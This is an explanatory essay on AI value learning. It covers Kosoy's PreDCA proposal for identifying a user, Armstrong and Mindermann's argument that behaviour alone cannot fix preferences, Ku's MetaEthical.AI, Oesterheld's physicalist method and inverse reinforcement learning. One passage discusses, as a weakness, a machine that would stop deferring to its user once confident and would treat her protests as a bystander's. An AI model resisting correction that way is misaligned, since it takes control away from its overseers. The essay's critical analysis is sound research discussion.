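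A critic made this more troubling with a program that simulates a person in a room, where a computer shocks the person if it finds a contradiction. The program outputs whether the person screams. This output also depends only on whether there is a contradiction, so the test might seem to imply that an ordinary search for contradictions contains a person in pain. Kosoy replies that simulating a person involves many other outputs, including everything the person does before the scream, and that the world contains information about those outputs only if something simulates the person. The reply works well for whole people, because one bit can't hold the information in a lifetime of behaviour, but it doesn't make the test accurate for small programs.

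Another objection is that the simulators in the malign-prior argument could pose as the user. They count as precursors because they could have declined to run the simulation. In the first version of PreDCA, the machine would look for precursors that were clearly not humans, animals or earlier AI systems, and discard any hypothesis that contained them. This filter requires a reliable way to tell a human from a simulator, and Kosoy had no concrete plan for one.

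Kosoy later thought that this filter might be unnecessary, because of what *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture. The conjecture is that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

Ordinary learners needn't agree in this way. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob, so simulators have more reason to reproduce her experiences than his. An ordinary learner in Alice's position would take the simulation hypothesis more seriously than one in Bob's. But if Alice watches Bob closely, a convincing simulation of her experiences has to include a simulation of Bob. If Bob is a physicalist, he looks for every place his program runs, so he should expect to be in that simulation too. If the machine is Alice and the user is Bob, every hypothesis the machine takes seriously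 should contain the user, and the user should find it about as plausible as the machine does.

A critic suggested that simulators could still slightly delay the signals between the user and the machine while reacting faster themselves. Kosoy replied that a simulation has to reproduce everything the machine can see, including its exchanges with the user, or the machine's observations will refute it. A tiny delay would leave the user within the threshold. If the simulators were also within it, there would be two users and the machine would discard the hypothesis.

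But the simulators might model the user only roughly. The machine receives data about her face and typing, not every cell in her brain, so a crude imitation might produce convincing data without counting as an agent. The simulators could then be the only agents within the threshold. Kosoy considers this a more serious concern and suggests letting rough versions of agents count as possible users. It is also possible that any imitation able to produce convincing data would have to be an agent with similar goals. Neither idea has been worked out.

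The conjecture has no proof, and it may need further assumptions. Kosoy has noted that the argument becomes circular if the two agents must have similar goals, since the machine is supposed to get its goals from the user this way. It is also unclear whether people reason like physicalist agents.

The objection with the most serious practical consequences is that the machine wouldn't defer to anyone once it was confident. If it believes it has found the user and understood her values, it will follow her instructions only as far as those values recommend. Kosoy acknowledges this weakness, but considers willingness to accept correction too poorly defined to build a proposal on. Tools for inspecting the machine's reasoning might help, and some weaker safeguards may be possible. The proposal therefore depends heavily on its definitions, because a machine that had confidently chosen the wrong person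 would treat the real user's protests as a bystander's.

### Work since 2023

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* renamed the proposal Physicalist Superimitation, because the machine pursues the user's goals as she does but more effectively. It describes the proposal as an informal model, which Kosoy planned to turn into a rigorous toy model, then a more realistic one, and only later a working system. Kosoy has since renamed the proposal Computational Superimitation.

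Kosoy and Appel found that, because the test can't show that a program isn't running, agents in the underlying framework could only have goals for which running more programs never makes things worse. They called this the monotonicity principle and admitted that people's preferences seem to violate it. For example, someone might want nobody to run a simulation of a person being tortured, and a machine bound by the principle would ignore that wish. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents a version of the framework without this restriction, and Kosoy now considers the problem apparently solved.

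Most of Kosoy's recent work has been on more basic questions. Kosoy announced two papers in 2025, one of which studies learners that may give several answers when they are unsure. The other, *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, written with Appel as first author, studies decisions under sets of probability distributions. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, a funding proposal for Kosoy's two-person research group, describes Physicalist Superimitation as "one candidate approach" and lists other priorities, such as how learners exploit the way complex things are built from simpler parts.

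Kosoy still hopes to build a superintelligent machine on some version of the proposal, but only after the theory is far more developed and its assumptions have been tested extensively, both through theoretical work and with scaled-down models. Even then, Kosoy would build it only if other projects were about to build an unsafe machine and refused to pause, making it impossible to wait for stronger evidence. As of 2026, nobody has published a proof that the procedure finds the right user, even in a toy model.

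## From a person's brain to what the person values

Suppose a machine has identified the right person, whether from data about her or from her part in its own history. It may even have a complete model of her brain and be able to predict what she would do in any situation. This isn't enough to determine her values, because what people do depends on how they choose as well as on what they want. For example, a passenger on the train to Leeds may want to go there or may have misread the departure board.

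In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person's behaviour into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p contains all the person's skills, habits and biases, and turns any reward function into a policy. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's policy π if p(R) = π. The machine needs R, but it can only observe π.

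### Tea or coffee

Suppose the adviser takes tea whenever somebody offers her tea or coffee. Three pairs compatible with this are:

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What the machine should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Coffee |
| Indifferent: takes tea out of fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Either |

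The same construction works for a person's whole life. In the rational pair, the reward is 1 for whatever she would do in each situation and 0 for everything else. Reversing both the planner and the reward gives the anti-rational pair. The indifferent planner ignores the reward, so her behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

The machine can't rule out a large loss by being cautious. If one drink has a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the machine doesn't know which is which, bringing tea may earn 2 less than the better choice. Tossing a coin earns 1 less on average. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues showing that if the reward could be anything, no policy can guarantee a loss smaller than half the worst possible one.

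Anyone could test the squaring box by entering 4 and seeing whether the answer was 16 or 40. Here the machine can already correctly predict what she would do in every situation, so there is no further trial to run.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

A simplicity prior won't reliably favour the sensible explanation over one in which she hates tea and always defeats her own aims, because reversing a planner and its reward takes only two minus signs, however many biases the planner contains. If the sensible pair takes a million bits to describe, the reversed pair takes about a million too, and the programming language could determine which is slightly shorter.

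The three simple pairs may also be shorter than the sensible one. In any compatible pair, running the planner on the reward gives her policy. A short program can then turn that policy into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent pair, so each of these is at most slightly longer than the shortest compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any language in which such conversions are short.

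They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer, because it has to specify how biased she is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Her policy includes the price she would pay, but not how much of that price is due to bias. People from different cultures disagree about what is rational, and someone's account of their own values can change with the order of the questions. The conjecture is plausible, but even if it is false, the problem of the reversed pair remains.

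The reversed pair has the same parts with the signs changed, so it also separates goals from habits and predicts the same behaviour. If someone moves the tea to another cupboard, "she wants tea" predicts where she will go, and so does the reversed pair. Even if separating goals from habits makes behaviour easier to describe, that is not a reason to reject the reversed pair.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Limiting only the length of the reward still permits the indifferent pair, whose reward is always zero, and limiting only the length of the planner permits the other two. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex still permits combinations of these pairs, such as the indifferent pair on weekdays and the rational pair at weekends.

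In a discussion with Armstrong, a reader describes using a knife to make a sandwich instead of stabbing themselves, which seems enough to reject the anti-rational and indifferent pairs. Armstrong replies that many bad pairs would survive a few such tests. The test also works only if we assume that the reader didn't want to be stabbed, which is a claim about values.

People nevertheless judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. According to *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, a machine could predict human behaviour perfectly and still conclude, without being wrong, that people are fully rational.

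### What the mechanism adds

Knowing how a person makes a choice can help show what the person values. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob's confidence suggests that his is even stronger. She stays in. She may want to win money and have judged the hands by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged them by his manner. Either reward would explain her choice, though the two are exact opposites. Someone who knew her algorithm could tell whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's behaviour.

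This works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm mean. Suppose we find a number that rises with the strength of Alice's cards, and she stays in when it exceeds 0.5. The number could be her estimate of the chance of winning, if she wants to win, or a completely mistaken estimate of the chance of losing, if she wants to lose. The circuit is the same in both cases, and no part of a brain is labeled as the reward.

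Armstrong makes the point with an even simpler agent, whose full algorithm we know. It keeps pressing one button until an observer presses a switch, then presses a second button instead, and returns to the first if the observer presses the switch again. Perhaps it wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from an obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

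This agent may be too simple to have preferences, and a brain offers many more clues. For example, a designer could require that whatever we call preferences change more slowly than whatever we call beliefs. Such requirements can exclude many labellings, but they have to come from the designer.

### A charitable reading of the brain

June Ku's project MetaEthical.AI, which *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* introduces, combines several requirements of this kind. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and the brains in it. For each brain, it looks for the decision algorithm, with beliefs and preferences, that best meets these conditions, set out in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*:

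- **Matching causes:** a mapping translates brain states into states of the algorithm. Letting the brain change and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm.
- **Compression:** the algorithm gives a much shorter description of how the brain changes.
- **Charity:** the beliefs are coherent, and the choices serve the preferences.
- **Ambition:** the algorithm explains as much as possible.

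Charity counts against reading the adviser's tea drinking as anti-rational, and ambition counts against reading it as indifferent, because that leaves her habit unexplained. Compression counts against a reward function that just lists everything she would do.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because charity is a normative assumption. Deciding how much charity to apply is difficult. Suppose she would enjoy coffee more but takes tea because she never stops to think. If we apply too much charity, we interpret her mistake as a preference for tea. The conditions can conflict, and a scan of her brain wouldn't show how much compression to give up for an interpretation that makes her more rational.

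Ku's proposal deals with mistakes partly by using a person's own standards for deciding what to value. It simulates many ways she might develop and gives more weight to those that better satisfy these standards without distorting her values for unrelated reasons. A reader objected, "One person's bias may be another person's taste." Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that doesn't come from satisfying the person's own standards. But the machine has to identify those standards by the same charitable reading.

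Another objection in the discussion of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* is that the inside of a brain may not be enough to determine what the person values. A thermostat's spring opens and closes a switch, but whether its goal is to heat or cool the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku replies that brains can refer to outside things through descriptions such as "the cause of this sensation", as causal descriptivists propose. The critic also asks who would find the chosen algorithm a better explanation, since a being that could predict every particle in the adviser's brain would have no need to attribute desires to her. Ku holds that her brain states count as desires if they play the right role, whether or not anyone needs to describe them that way. This view of desires is reasonable, but someone still has to specify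 the role.

### Goals that few policies serve as well

Kosoy's proposal for finding the user also includes a rule for inferring what the user wants. *PreDCA* gives it as a formula for the probability that an agent has the utility function U:

Pr[U] ∝ 2^(−K(U)) / Pr[a random policy serves U at least as well as the agent's own policy]

K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest program for U. The rule favours simple goals that the agent serves better than most random policies would.

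Suppose the adviser has chosen tea on each of 20 days, and a random policy picks tea or coffee with equal probability each day. Suppose also that "drink tea" and "drink coffee" each take 10 bits, and that indifference takes 2 bits.

| Goal | Chance that a random policy does as well | Relative weight |
|---|---|---|
| Drink tea | 2⁻²⁰ | 2¹⁰ |
| Drink coffee | 1 | 2⁻¹⁰ |
| Indifferent | 1 | 2⁻² |

The rule makes a liking for tea about a million times more probable than a liking for coffee, and 4,096 times more probable than indifference. It avoids the reversed pair by assuming that people tend to serve their own goals.

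One objection is that the rule may choose the goal "act exactly as this brain acts". Suppose the person drinks tea on 900 of 1,000 days. A random policy would choose tea at least that often with probability of about 2⁻⁵³⁵, but would match her choice on every day with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The rule therefore favours the goal of matching her exactly if its program is less than about 465 bits longer than the program for "drink tea". A program for a brain is far longer than that, but a full policy covers every situation she might face, and matching that many choices could more than offset the extra length. The resulting goal would be useless because she already achieves it perfectly, mistakes included. This resembles the strawberry case, where a model of the labeller gained an advantage by predicting the labeller's mistakes.

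The reply is to use a simplicity prior for the random policies too. An exact copy of her policy is then improbable roughly in proportion to the length of the program for the goal, so the two effects cancel. A simple goal does better if only complicated policies achieve it as well as hers does. But a program that searches exhaustively for the best way to achieve a goal can be short, so this reply seems to need a limit on computing time. Kosoy's measure of intelligence does take computing resources into account. Kosoy regards the formula as a first guess and hopes to prove that the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent determines its utility function almost uniquely.

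Another objection concerns what people would value after more thought. Suppose one utility function measures happiness by certain chemicals in the brain, while another excludes the happiness of a brain in a vat. An ordinary person's behaviour might serve both about equally well. If the chemical version is 30 bits shorter, the rule makes it about a billion times more probable.

### Preferences of a physical structure

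Kosoy's formula compares policies, so it needs a boundary between the agent's inputs and outputs and the rest of the world. *Formalizing preference utilitarianism in physical world models* (Oesterheld, 2015) instead starts from a physical model in which the world is a grid of cells, as in the Game of Life. A structure is any finite set of cells with particular values, and a utility function u scores the whole history of the world.

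Oesterheld imagines that somebody chose the structure in order to maximise u. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of u given the structure:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) · P(u) / P(structure)

P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick this structure, and P(u) can be a simplicity prior. If a great many structures serve u equally well, the chooser is unlikely to pick any particular one. So an object doesn't count as wanting disorder just because it increases disorder, as almost everything does.

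Suppose the chooser can select one of four brains, one for each possible sequence of tea and coffee on two occasions. Given a liking for tea, the chooser picks the brain that drinks tea both times with probability 0.85 and each of the others with probability 0.05. Given a liking for coffee, the same probabilities apply, with the brain that drinks coffee both times as the favored one. Given indifference, the chooser picks each brain with probability 0.25. If the prior is 0.25 for tea, 0.25 for coffee and 0.5 for indifference, a brain that drinks tea both times prefers tea with probability 0.61, is indifferent with probability 0.36 and prefers coffee with probability 0.04.

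Oesterheld averages over all utility functions instead of selecting the most probable one. This keeps some of the uncertainty in the result, but it makes each function's scale matter, because doubling a utility function doubles its influence without changing the preferences it represents. The method also applies to every structure in the world. Rocks should mostly get utility functions that are indifferent to everything, but Oesterheld warns that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total.

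The chooser is imaginary, so no data could establish what it would have picked. Defining its choices also requires a theory of rational decision, and philosophers still disagree about which one is correct. A utility function that rewards the existence of exactly this brain raises the same difficulty as Kosoy's exact copy. Oesterheld relies on the prior to make such functions improbable, but hasn't shown that it makes them improbable enough.

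### When the planner is known

Inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer rewards from behaviour, usually assumes a planner. A common choice is soft optimality, under which a person chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. If the adviser chooses tea over coffee 88% of the time, then tea's value to her exceeds coffee's by ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2.

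Even with this assumption, behaviour doesn't fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that adding β·E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward r(s, a) doesn't change the policy, where Φ(s) is any number assigned to state s, s′ is the next state, and β is the discount for waiting one step. Suppose β is 0.9, and she collects a token and exchanges it for tea one step later. A reward of 1 for the tea leads to the same choices as a reward of 0.9 for the token and nothing for the tea.

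If the café stopped accepting tokens, someone who only wanted tea would stop collecting them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews a general result of this kind from 2021, which shows that observing behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics identifies the reward up to a constant. A 2024 result shows that observing experts with different planning horizons identifies their discount factors as well. But more environments can't rule out the reversed pair, because someone with reversed rewards and a reversed planner would act the same way in all of them.

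The results also depend on assuming the right planner. If the assumption is wrong, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes, the calculation still gives a well-defined reward, but it may not be the person's. Several recent papers therefore use more realistic planners:

- *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some irrational choices by imperfect memory, but assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works.
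- *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) assumes that paying attention is costly, and infers a set of possible utilities and attention costs from behaviour in several environments.
- Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study people who are still learning to get what they want. They prove that an observer can infer the reward with guaranteed accuracy in some settings, and that no such guarantee is possible in others.

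### Can data support the assumptions?

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using tasks with known rewards to learn how people choose. One might pay the adviser for each correct forecast, see where she goes wrong, and allow for similar errors elsewhere. This assumes that she wants the money and that she makes the same kinds of errors when nobody is paying her. More data can help test the second assumption but not the first, because an anti-rational adviser who hated money would earn just as much.

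Asking her what she wants has a similar limitation. Her answers are part of her policy, and they are evidence about her values only if she is honest and knows what she values.

Data can also test parts of the other methods. Brain recordings could show whether one of Ku's algorithms matches the causes of the adviser's behaviour and how well it compresses them. They couldn't show that the charitable reading is right, or that people serve their real goals better than chance, as Kosoy's rule assumes. These assumptions are mild, and hardly anyone would suggest that the adviser hates tea. The hard questions are those on which sensible people disagree, such as how much of the price she would pay for chocolate reflects a bias.

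Inferring some values from others could reduce the number of hard cases. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that this is possible because human values have a rational structure. For example, if the adviser values her health and believes that walking improves it, she probably values walking too. This would help with values that she never has an opportunity to act on, but it assumes that her values have this structure.

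A machine could also allow for the uncertainty that remains. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing whatever does best under the worst reward function consistent with the data. If the data fit both a liking for tea and an equally strong liking for coffee, this does no better than tossing a coin. But suppose the machine has ruled out the reversed pair and is unsure only whether she likes tea or just takes the nearest cup. It can then put a cup of tea beside her, which is a good choice either way.
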